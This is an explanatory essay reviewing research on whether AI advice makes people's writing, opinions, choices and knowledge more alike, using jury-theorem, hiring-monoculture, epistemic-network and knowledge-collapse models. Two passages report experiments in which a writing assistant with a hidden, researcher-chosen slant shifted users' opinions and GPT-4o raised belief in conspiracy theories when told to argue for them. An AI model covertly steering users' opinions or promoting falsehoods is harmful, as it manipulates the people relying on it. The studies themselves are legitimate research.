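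One study found that language models often give similar answers when they receive the same request repeatedly. In 79 per cent of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, whereas randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some models used identical phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies, both began part of a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

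Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these high scores should not be compared with the scores of random pairs. Most random pairs answer different requests, so they would have little in common whoever wrote them. Two answers to the same request share a topic, and often a length and a tone, even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer's team therefore measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

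| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |
| Pairs with different ideas, as judged by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Pairs with different ideas, as grouped by their embeddings | 61% | 32% |

The figures in the top row come from a setting meant to increase variety. Even so, pairs in general passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that a real effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with random pairs implied.

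The two groups also disagree about the original study's most prominent example. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, they saw two main clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and weaving in 13.6 per cent, and the rest were many rarer comparisons. In answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 of their models, a river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. So there were not two main clusters, but the answers were still heavily concentrated on one metaphor. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which made time an unusually favourable example for the original study's claim.

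Neither study shows whether models are more repetitive than people. Writers have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, and a crowd of people might well do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of them. This could become a general problem for research on homogenisation, which needs people who haven't used AI.

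Across three studies, Moon, Green and Kushlev (2024) found that essays by people added two to eight times as much to the collective diversity of ideas as essays by GPT-4, according to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026). Together with the brainstorming results, this makes it likely that answers from a model are less varied than answers from many people, at least for the older models in those studies. But GPT-4 wrote its essays in full. People who take one suggestion and write the rest themselves should lose much less variety, as the short-story results suggest.

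### What pushes people towards the same answers

A language model learns from a huge amount of text which words tend to follow which, so it gives common phrases and ideas a higher probability than rare ones. This doesn't have to reduce variety, because a model could still produce rare answers as often as people do. But models often produce the most common patterns even more often than they appear in the training data, which researchers call *mode collapse*. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* cites several studies in which the later stages of training, which make a model helpful and safe, reduced variety further.

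Preference models may contribute to this. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of many answers to open-ended requests. When several answers had similar average ratings, preference models' scores matched the human ratings less well. Training an AI on such scores could teach it to favour one of several equally good answers. Jiang and colleagues didn't train a model this way to measure the effect.

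A model's narrow habits matter more when many people use it. Models from different companies are also similar, so people who ask a second model for another opinion may get much the same one. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared training data, or training on other models' output, could explain the similarity, but they didn't test either explanation.

For writing to become more alike, people also have to accept what the AI suggests. Sourati and colleagues describe a study by Dang and colleagues in which writers tended to choose from a model's suggested continuations instead of writing instructions for what they wanted. They accepted a suggestion if it was good enough. This is sensible for each writer, who saves time and gets a decent sentence, but two people who would have written different sentences may both accept the same suggestion.

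AI may even affect people who don't use it. In conversation, people tend to match one another's tone, so someone who receives polished, friendly emails written with AI may begin to write that way too. Sourati and colleagues argue that AI is narrowing what counts as good writing in American college applications. If admissions staff get used to a certain kind of essay, an applicant who writes without AI may feel she has to imitate it. These effects are plausible, but much of the support for them comes from older research on how people influence one another's language.

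Finally, if people publish AI text and developers train the next model on it, that model learns from a less varied sample. Developers also generate training text with AI on purpose, because paying people to write it is expensive. Sourati and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues, who found that a model's language became less varied when they trained it on text from other models. The size of this effect in commercial models will depend on how much human writing developers keep in the training data and how well they filter the rest.

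### Writing outside the laboratory

Most of the evidence from outside experiments concerns wording. Sourati and colleagues report, partly from their own earlier research, that style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing, and they attribute this to language models. The timing fits, but style also changes for other reasons, such as new moderation rules or a change in who posts, and it is hard to separate their effects from AI's using only a trend over time.

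Readers can often guess something about a person's background, age or mood from how she writes. Sourati and colleagues found that this became harder with text from language models. They also cite research by Alvero and colleagues, which found that college application essays written by AI resembled those of applicants from richer groups and varied less within each group. Such an essay could describe an applicant's life accurately and still make her sound like someone else.

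In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Indian participants wrote about topics from their own culture, such as food, with suggestions from an AI. The suggestions changed what they mentioned as well as how they worded it, and their essays lost references to local rituals and symbols. Their writing became more like that of the American participants, rather than both groups moving towards a neutral style.

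### Opinions and choices

In an experiment on opinions, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write with a language model that the researchers had set up to favour one side. According to Sourati and colleagues, the model had a positive slant for some participants and a negative one for others. People adopted the model's slant in their writing, and their answers to a survey afterwards had also moved in the same direction.

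This experiment shows that a writing assistant can change people's stated opinions without openly arguing with them. But it bears only partly on accurate AI, because the researchers chose the slant, and harm from a deliberate, undisclosed slant fails the correctness test. The experiment is more relevant to slants that nobody chose. Sourati and colleagues cite several studies in which models tended to express mainstream, often Western, opinions by default. If an unintended slant affects writers as a deliberate one does, an assistant that its developer considers neutral could also change their stated opinions. An unintended slant may be weaker, though, which would make the effect smaller.

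Models can influence people's opinions without making them more alike. In the experiment, the two models pulled people in opposite directions, so the two groups' opinions should have moved apart. Opinions converge if most people use models that lean the same way, or if a model moves people with unusual views towards the centre. A model that adapted to each user's politics could move people further apart.

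It's therefore hard to predict from this experiment how AI affects political or moral opinion in a whole country. To measure that, researchers would have to track people's opinions over several years and separate the effect of AI from that of news, parties and social media. They would have to measure the spread of opinions as well as the average, because if everyone became slightly more favourable to a policy, the average would rise but people would disagree as much as before.

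AI might also make people's everyday choices more alike. In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* (2026), Sandra Matz, a computational social scientist at Columbia Business School, says that someone who asks AI to suggest a film or a wall colour gets the most likely answer, which in her view is the average one. She says that AI tends to offer safe choices even within a person's own tastes.

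Suppose a woman who loves horror films asks an AI for a recommendation, and it suggests one of the most famous. The suggestion fits her taste, and she may enjoy the film. But if the AI does the same for every horror fan, they will all watch the same few films, and obscure ones will lose their audience. Horror fans would still differ from people who prefer romances, so a study that compared only people's favourite genres would miss the change.

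Matz's explanation seems strongest for vague requests. If the AI is told only that a user likes horror, a famous film is the safest suggestion. If it is also told that she has seen all the famous ones and prefers silent films from the 1920s, the best prediction for her may be a very unusual film. So a personalised AI can predict what is likely without making people's choices conventional. Whether it does so in practice depends on how much information it has about each user and how cautious its training has made its suggestions.

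### Ways of reasoning

People can think differently even when they know the same facts. Sourati and colleagues describe research in the United States in which Menominee children, who are Native American, often grouped animals by ecological relationships, such as a shared habitat. European-American children more often grouped them by biological category. Both ways are valid, and each is useful for different purposes. An AI that always explained animals by biological category could be accurate and still make the ecological way less familiar.

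Sourati and colleagues worry that something similar could happen to reasoning in general. Developers have found that models solve many problems better when they work through explicit steps in order. Users who see many answers explained this way might come to see it as the correct way to reason, and trust intuition or analogy less. Sourati and colleagues present this as a risk rather than a finding. Much of their evidence on reasoning concerns how models solve problems, and they say we still need studies that follow people's reasoning over time.

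Science provides some indirect evidence. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an analysis of 67.9 million research papers from 1980 to 2024, in which scientists who used AI did better individually while science as a whole became narrower. Most of that period came before chatbots, and the analysis included older kinds of machine learning. The narrowing may therefore come less from borrowed reasoning than from scientists choosing questions that suit AI methods, such as those with plenty of data. Scientists also chose whether to use AI, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

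Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) report a more direct test in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They used data from an earlier project in which 73 teams of human researchers had tested, in many different ways, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each on the same question and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

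The agents used a variety of methods. Claude Code tried about 53 statistical models per run on average, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a human team. Alizadeh and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to compare the choices behind each pair of statistical models, such as which countries and measures to include. The median was about 0.45 for both Claude Code and the human teams, so Claude Code's analyses differed from one another about as much as the human ones did. The agents' estimates were mostly close to those of the human teams.

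The results for Codex are less encouraging. It matched the human teams in the number of models it tried, but its models were much more alike than theirs, with a median similarity of 0.70. Alizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that Codex matched the teams' methodological diversity therefore holds only for the first measure. Both agents also narrowed the choice of countries. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with two of Claude Code's 20 runs and one of Codex's. If every researcher relied on these agents, the field might try more statistical methods but learn less about Eastern Europe.

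This is good evidence against the idea that AI always reduces the variety of methods. But it covers only one research question, and the agents worked without human intervention, so it doesn't show whether researchers who use such agents would start to think alike.

### When AI adds variety

AI can also give people ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had. In a large experiment, Ashkinaze and colleagues showed people example ideas before asking them for their own. Some saw only ideas from earlier participants, while others saw a few or many from an AI. Each person's idea could then become an example for later participants in the same group, so the researchers could track how the group's ideas developed. Showing people many AI ideas made the group's ideas more diverse, but it didn't make individual ideas more creative.

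This is almost the opposite of what happened in the brainstorming studies, and the difference in design may explain why. Participants in the toy task could ask ChatGPT to do the work and submit what it wrote. Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants saw the AI's ideas as examples, alongside other people's, and then had to think of their own. This is closer to the version of the charity event in which the AI gives everyone five suggestions and they still come up with four ideas of their own.

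In a study outside the laboratory, Shin and colleagues (2023) found that human Go players made more novel moves after AI became better than any human at the game. Players could study the AI's games for ideas that people had missed for centuries, but they still had to choose their own moves in a match. Because Go has a clear winner, they also had a reason to abandon a fashionable move once opponents learned to beat it, which is feedback that someone writing a college essay doesn't get.

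However, a move can be novel compared with past play and still be the same as what other people are playing now. If every professional adopted the same new opening from the same AI, novelty would rise at first even as their games became more alike. The Go study is therefore strong evidence against the claim that AI traps people in old ideas, but weaker evidence that their ideas stay different from one another's.

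## Why variety matters when the common answer is usually right

If people come to agree because an AI keeps giving them the right answer, they seem to have made progress. Few people regret that almost everyone now thinks the Earth goes round the Sun. So even good evidence that views and ideas are growing more alike doesn't show harm, and anyone who thinks the change is a loss has to explain what the variety was good for.

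### Dialogues that reduced conspiracy beliefs

The best evidence that AI can bring people to agree on the truth comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. They then discussed it for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue them out of it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. Belief hardly changed in a control group who talked to the AI about something else. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the AI's claims as true and none as false.

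*Science* later attached a warning to the article. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset, and that the article and the analysis code applied different screening rules. The corrected version of *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, released in September 2026, covers 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and still shows a fall in belief of about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

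The original team also replicated the result in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), where belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale after dialogues with GPT-5.2, against 1.4 points in the control group. In a separate experiment with GPT-4, they removed one feature of the dialogue at a time. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds and presenting the exchange as a debate made no detectable difference, though the experiment could have missed differences of less than about six points. But when the AI had to persuade without evidence or arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points instead of 10.9. The AI still told these people that their theory was false, so most of the usual effect seems to come from its reasons rather than from deference to its verdict.

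These dialogues moved people towards the accepted view, but most did not fully accept it. After talking to GPT-5.2, participants still rated their theory at 66 on average, where 50 meant "uncertain". The psychologist Robbie Sutton made the same point about the original study in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*.

AI can also lead people away from the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. GPT-4o raised their belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. Telling it to use only accurate claims cut the rise to 4.6 points and left the debunking about as effective as before. So an AI's ability to persuade people of something doesn't show that it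 is true. The optimistic view depends on AI being usually right, which is mostly assumed in the arguments below.

### A vote with and without a shared adviser

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a result now known as the *jury theorem*. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and their mistakes are independent of one another. Then a majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than a majority of a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number of voters n, the chance is

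P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n.

Suppose 101 residents vote on whether closing the high street to cars would cut the shops' takings, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. A majority of three residents would be right about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of all 101 about 98 per cent. On average, about 40 of the 101 would be wrong, and the majority would be wrong only if at least 51 were.

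Now suppose they all ask the same AI, which is right 90 per cent of the time, and vote as it advises. Each resident's vote is now much more likely to be correct, but the majority's chance of being right falls from 98 per cent to 90, because whenever the AI is wrong, all 101 people are wrong. Over a hundred such votes, the town would get about ten wrong instead of two.

If the AI is right more than about 98 per cent of the time, however, the town does better by following it. This argument for variety therefore works only if the AI still makes some mistakes.

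It also depends on how many people follow the AI. If its mistakes are independent of the residents' own, the majority's chance of being right changes as follows:

| Residents who follow the AI | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 5 | 99% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 101 | 90% |

The town's vote is more accurate when a few residents follow the AI, because the AI is right more often than they are. On these assumptions, the best weight for a voter is the logarithm of her odds of being right, so the AI should have about 5.4 times the weight of one resident (log(0.9/0.1) ÷ log(0.6/0.4)). Thirty followers give it far too much weight, because the other 71 residents can then almost never outvote it when it is wrong, even though most of the town still thinks independently.

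The theorem's assumptions favour the town without AI. Neighbours read the same newspapers and talk to one another, so their mistakes were never fully independent, and the majority's true chance of being right without AI may be well below 98 per cent. And if each resident had only a 45 per cent chance of being right, perhaps because of a popular misconception, the majority would be right only about 16 per cent of the time, and everyone would do better to follow the AI.

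People who use AI don't all get the same advice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn of a possible "monoculture of advice", but they expect it to depend on conditions such as how few companies supply the models, how differently people phrase their questions and how often they act on the answers. The jury theorem's result depends on whether the models are wrong about the same questions, which studies of similar wording can't show.

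Sharing an adviser also makes agreement less informative. If 90 of the 101 residents reach the same answer separately, a newcomer has very strong evidence that it is right. If they all asked one AI, she has learned only the AI's answer. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues worry that public agreement could come to depend on assumptions built into the models instead of on shared evidence. They add that this would be hard to notice. A newspaper's rivals can publicly criticise a slanted story, but conversations with a chatbot are private.

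### Firms that share a better ranking

A shared adviser can also hurt employers, who compete for the same people, unlike voters, who are all trying to answer one question. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own evaluator or an algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately. The two evaluators make independent mistakes, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

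Suppose two firms are each hiring one person, and one candidate, Nadia, is excellent while the others are equally mediocre. Each firm's own evaluator ranks her first 60 per cent of the time and third or lower otherwise. The algorithm ranks her first 70 per cent of the time, second 10 per cent of the time and lower otherwise. If both firms use their own evaluators, and these err independently, both fail to rank her first 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so she is hired 84 per cent of the time. If both use the algorithm, they hire the top two candidates from the same ranking, so she is hired 80 per cent of the time.

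Yet neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring Nadia, averaged over going first and going second.

| This firm uses | The other uses its own evaluator | The other uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 42% | 39% |
| The algorithm | At least 49% | 40% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40 per cent chance instead of 42. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone's journey.

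They prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold:

- **Preference for the first position:** take two independent rankings of equal accuracy that disagree about who is best. On average, the candidate at the top of either ranking is better than the candidate in second place on that same ranking.
- **Preference for weaker competition:** the firm that hires second does better on average if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

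Under these conditions, there is always some algorithm, more accurate than the firms' own evaluators, that both firms will rationally adopt even though it will leave them with worse hires overall.

The first condition is easier to understand with a single committee that wants to hire two people. After ranking the candidates and hiring its favourite, it can either hire the runner-up or meet again and make a fresh ranking. If the same person comes top again, the committee has lost nothing on average. If someone else comes top, that person is on average better than the original runner-up. So the committee should meet again. Two firms that share an algorithm are like a committee that hires the runner-up instead, because they have to work down one list.

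Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, study how much firms can lose in this way, using a more general model with any number of firms and sources of advice. They assume, roughly, that each ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. They prove that when no firm can gain by switching sources alone, the firms together get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement. They find this reassuring, but it allows a loss of up to half. In Nadia's case, the best arrangement is for only one firm to use the algorithm, which gives her at least an 88 per cent chance (49 + 39) of being hired. When both firms use it, her chance is 80 per cent, roughly a tenth lower. The guarantee also weakens if the rankings are systematically biased, and it can disappear.

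Like the jury theorem, this argument holds only if some error remains. If the algorithm put Nadia in its top two more than 84 per cent of the time, the firms would do better by sharing it than by each using its own evaluator.

### Scientists who agree too soon

Variety can be useful even if everyone's information is accurate. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this with a computer model in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Suppose doctors know that the standard treatment cures half of their patients. A new treatment is slightly better, but nobody knows that yet. Each doctor uses whichever treatment she currently thinks is better, then sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

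If the first trials of the new treatment go badly by chance, every doctor who hears about them will return to the standard one. Nobody will then be testing the new treatment, so no further evidence can correct the mistake. In Zollman's simulations, communities where everyone saw everyone's results reached agreement faster, but they settled on the worse treatment more often than communities where people heard only from a few neighbours. Slow communication kept some doctors testing the new treatment long enough to find that it worked.

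Zollman gave a possible real example in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). Some early researchers suspected that bacteria caused stomach ulcers, but most of the field dropped the idea after an influential 1954 study failed to find the bacteria. In the 1980s, researchers showed that the idea was right.

An AI that gave every doctor an accurate summary of the trials so far could have the same effect as a fully connected network. The summary would favour the standard treatment because the early evidence does. Admitting uncertainty wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the doctors in Zollman's model already take account of how little evidence they have, and each still sensibly chooses the treatment that currently looks better.

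In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) tested the model across a wider range of settings and found that restricting communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, small studies and little difference between the two options. In easier cases, communities that shared everything were about as reliable and much faster. Scientists at the edge of knowledge may often face hard problems, but nobody has shown that Zollman's result holds in their usual situation.

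There are also remedies that don't restrict what people know. Zollman found that stubborn scientists, who need a lot of evidence to change their minds, can protect a fully connected community from agreeing too soon. A funder could also pay a few teams to keep testing the unpopular treatment. So the model is a better argument for keeping several lines of research open than for keeping scientists away from a good AI.

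### Whether diversity beats ability

A bolder claim is that a varied group can solve problems better than a group of the most able people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rely on a version of it when they cite the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who argues that differences in how people think let groups outperform experts. Much of the theoretical support comes from *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) by Lu Hong and Scott Page.

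Hong and Page simulated problem solvers looking for the highest value on a ring of 2,000 numbers. Each had a short list of step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 9. A solver checked the numbers those distances ahead of its position, moved if it found a higher one, and stopped when none was higher. In a team, the next member continued from wherever the last one had got stuck. Teams of randomly chosen solvers tended to beat teams of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers used similar steps and got stuck in the same places.

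Hong and Page also proved a theorem with the same message. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem's assumptions make the result almost trivial. Under those assumptions, the team of the best solvers consists of copies of one solver, so it can do no better than that solver alone. The assumptions also guarantee that a large enough random team has someone who can improve on any answer short of the best. Thompson concluded that Hong and Page's paper gives no basis for claims about real groups of people.

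Her criticism of the theorem is convincing, and the simulation also has a problem. Its numbers are random, so skill on one ring doesn't carry over to another. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) gave the solvers smoother problems, where skill does carry over, and teams of the best solvers could then come out ahead. Most human expertise seems to carry over in this way.

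A second person adds little if she gets stuck exactly where the first one did. This applies to a team whose members all ask the same AI for a way forward, if the AI offers a good solution that isn't the best one. But to improve on that solution, they need enough skill to find a better one and recognise it, which they don't gain just by thinking differently from the AI.

### Mill on true beliefs and different lives

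In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued for protecting unpopular opinions partly because the common opinion may be false, or only part of the truth. A fully accurate adviser would remove both worries, but Mill also thought that a true belief becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth" when nobody contests it.

Mill meant that people forget the reasons for the belief and then gradually lose its meaning. Suppose everyone in a town agrees that free speech is important, because every AI explains convincingly that it is. When a speaker they all despise asks to hire the town hall, they may refuse without noticing that this conflicts with their belief. They still say free speech is important, but the belief no longer affects what they do. This problem goes beyond Hills's worry that individuals lack understanding. Mill thought that people should hear opposing arguments from someone who believes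 them, and nobody in this town holds the opposing view.

Mill expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity advanced, and thought human well-being could almost be measured by that number. But he saw the loss of real opponents as a drawback of this progress and wanted teachers to find a substitute. An AI could be that substitute, since it can argue for almost any position on request. The conspiracy dialogues came close to what Mill wanted, because people had to state their reasons and then met objections to them. His argument therefore applies mainly to people who accept the AI's conclusion without hearing the other side.

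Mill's argument also applies to some subjects more than others. He accepted that in mathematics all the argument is on one side, so people lose little by never meeting someone who denies a theorem. Part of his claim about moral and political beliefs is a prediction that they stop guiding what people do when nobody contests them. This prediction is plausible, but *On Liberty* supports it with observations, such as Christians professing principles they don't live by, rather than with systematic evidence.

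Mill's other argument is that people need different ways of living. He compared a life to a coat, which fits only if it is made to measure or chosen from a large stock. Suppose seven people in ten are happiest with a steady job near their family, and the rest are happier with something else. If an AI tells everyone that the steady job suits most people, it is accurate, and most of those who follow the advice do well. The other three in ten who follow it live lives that don't fit them, and they may find fewer examples of any alternative.

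As with film recommendations, an adviser that knew each person well enough could avoid this, so the argument is only against giving different people the same advice. But Mill also thought that people discover good ways of living partly by trying them. If that's right, even an excellent adviser may not know what would suit someone until that person, or someone similar, has tried it.

### What would remain if the AI never erred

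These arguments respond differently to improvements in AI.

| Argument for variety | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Condorcet's jury theorem | AI error |
| Kleinberg and Raghavan's shared ranking | AI error |
| Zollman's scientists | An unsettled question |
| Hong and Page's problem solvers | An unsettled question, since nobody yet knows the best solution |
| Mill on trying out ways of living | An unsettled question |
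| Mill on dead dogma | Neither |
| Mill on different lives | Neither, if everyone gets the same advice |

The two arguments that depend on AI error can still pass the correctness test, because an error in this sense needn't be a false statement. The AI could be right to tell both firms that another candidate is probably better than Nadia, and both would still miss out on her if she was in fact the better choice. More accurate AI would reduce this problem, though no adviser can be certain how a new employee will turn out.

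Better AI may also settle some open questions, but only if someone keeps gathering the evidence it needs, and people have less reason to gather it when they can ask AI for an answer (discussed below). The problem of dead dogma that worried Mill could get worse as AI improves, because people will have fewer reasons to argue with an adviser that is nearly always right.

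## How good advice can run down shared knowledge

Suppose an engineer tracks down a rare fault in her company's software and explains it on a public forum. Her main reward is that the software works again. If an AI tells her how to fix the next fault, she saves a day's work but learns nothing worth posting.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built an economic model of what could happen if everyone had an AI that gave good advice. In the model, a community's shared knowledge can shrink until nothing useful is left, because people make less effort to learn, even though the AI's advice stays good. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises Peterson's earlier work on knowledge collapse as arguing that reliance on AI narrows public knowledge, which is closer to homogenisation.

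### Why one person's learning helps others

The model separates general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of the case at hand, such as a particular patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both. A doctor who observes every symptom may still choose the wrong treatment if she doesn't understand the disease.

The same effort produces both kinds of knowledge. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and a little about medicine in general, and the general knowledge eventually reaches other doctors. But she decides how hard to work by thinking about her own patient, so the benefit to other doctors is an externality.

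When an AI gives a doctor good advice about a patient, she has much less reason to study the case herself. Her decision about that patient may well improve, but she adds less to what doctors know in general. Meanwhile, some of that knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear, so later doctors inherit less of it. The details of a case are less useful without general knowledge, so these doctors have less reason to study their own cases and add even less to what is known.

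### A simplified example

The numbers here are an illustration and not the paper's model. Let G be the stock of general knowledge and a the accuracy of the AI, both between 0 and 1. Each period, a fifth of the stock goes out of date. People replace some of it by learning, but they learn less when the AI is more accurate or the stock is smaller:

next period's stock = 0.8G + 0.4(1 − a)G, up to a maximum of 1

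If a is 0.4, learning adds 0.24G, which more than covers the 0.2G lost, so a full stock stays full. If a is 0.6, learning adds only 0.16G, so the stock shrinks by 4 per cent a period and halves in about 17 periods.

Suppose also that a decision succeeds only if the person gets both the general part and her own case right. The chance of getting the general part right is G. The chance of getting her own case right is 70 per cent with the less accurate AI and 80 per cent with the more accurate one. If the stock starts at 1, decisions succeed this often:

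| Periods since the AI arrived | AI accuracy 0.4 | AI accuracy 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 70% | 71% |
| 4 | 70% | 68% |
| 17 | 70% | 40% |

The first people to use the more accurate AI are better off, so a trial that ended with them would show only a benefit. By the fourth period, people would do better if everyone had always used the less accurate AI, even though the advice they get about their own cases is as good as ever.

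### The paper's model

In the example's formula, people learn less by assumption, whereas in the paper they choose how much effort to make. The equations below follow the paper but use simpler symbols.

In each period, a new group of people make two guesses each, one about a general fact that is the same for everyone and one about their own case. A guess is correct if it lands within one unit of the truth. Each person's payoff is

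value of her guesses − e^α/α

where e is her effort and α is a number above 1 that sets how quickly extra effort becomes costly. Getting both guesses right is worth 1. Getting only the general fact right is worth b, which is less than 1 and may be zero. Getting only her own case right is worth nothing.

People learn from signals, each of which is the truth plus some random error. The *precision* of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error, so a more accurate signal has a higher precision. There are three signals:

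- A person's own effort gives her a signal about her case, with precision λe.
- The AI gives her another signal about her case, with precision τ.
- The community pools everyone's effort, E, into a public signal about the general fact, with precision μE. Only later groups can use it.

If she starts with precision y₀ about her own case, she ends with Y = y₀ + λe + τ. The shared stock is X, the precision of what the community knows about the general fact. This fact drifts at random, which adds variance D each period, so next period's stock X′ is given by

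1/X′ = 1/(X + μE) + D

Effort makes the stock grow and drift makes it shrink. If h(p) is the chance that a guess with precision p is correct, a person's expected payoff is

b·h(X) + (1 − b)·h(X)·h(Y) − e^α/α

Effort benefits a person more when the community knows more, because h(X) multiplies h(Y). But h rises more and more slowly as precision grows, so effort benefits her less when the AI has already made Y large. Her effort doesn't change the X in her payoff, because the public signal comes too late for her and her share of it is tiny. She therefore ignores what she contributes to that signal.

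### When the stock collapses

Whether the stock can collapse depends on how strongly people respond to the reward for effort. In the model, the *elasticity* of this response is 1/(α − 1). An elasticity of 4 means people cut their effort by about 4 per cent when the reward falls by 1 per cent.

The stock of shared knowledge can collapse to zero once the elasticity exceeds 4. Suppose the stock is already very small and then halves. The reward for effort is roughly proportional to the square root of a small stock, so it falls by about 29 per cent. With an elasticity of 4, effort falls to a quarter of its previous level. The effort needed to maintain the stock also falls to a quarter, because drift does little damage when people know little, so 4 is the break-even point. With an elasticity of 6, effort would fall to an eighth, and the stock would keep shrinking.

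Above 4, the outcome also depends on the AI's accuracy. If accuracy is below a critical level, a community keeps a healthy stock of knowledge as long as it starts above a tipping point, and otherwise loses everything. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Once accuracy passes the critical level, every community ends with nothing, however much it knew at the start. The stock that a community can sustain drops suddenly to zero at the critical level instead of shrinking smoothly, so a community could look fairly healthy just before a small improvement in its AI led it to lose all its knowledge.

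If the elasticity is below 4, the stock of knowledge in any community that starts with some eventually settles at a level above zero, but that level is lower when the AI is more accurate.

### Why better advice can leave people worse off

More accurate AI improves decisions directly, but it also reduces the stock of shared knowledge that all decisions depend on. As accuracy rises, the direct benefit shrinks because people are already right about most of their own cases, and the damage grows because losing a little knowledge hurts more when there is less of it. Acemoglu and colleagues measure welfare as people's expected payoff once the stock has settled. They prove, under a technical condition on how much people know about their own case at the start, that welfare falls once accuracy passes a certain level, even when the elasticity is below 4.

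*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* describes another 2026 model, in which people choose between making an effort and using an AI whose benefit declines with use. Welfare can fall below its pre-AI level in that model too, so the result doesn't depend on one set of equations.

This harm passes the correctness test more clearly than most. In the equations, the AI's accuracy stays fixed as the stock of shared knowledge falls, so the damage doesn't come from the AI getting worse. As the AI approaches perfect accuracy about each person's case, welfare falls towards what it would be if nobody knew anything.

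That extreme result is a reason to check the model's assumptions. A patient who gets the right prescription can recover without knowing any pharmacology, because the prescription already incorporates the general knowledge. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that the AI informs people only about their own case and that this information is worthless without general knowledge. A defender of the model could reasonably reply that somebody had to discover the pharmacology before the AI could use it. But then the main danger is that AI advice goes out of date when nobody makes new discoveries, and the model's equations leave this out.

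### If something else replenishes the stock

AI might make the discoveries itself, although the model assumes it can't. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) call this the model's most vulnerable assumption. They point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are now part of biologists' shared knowledge.

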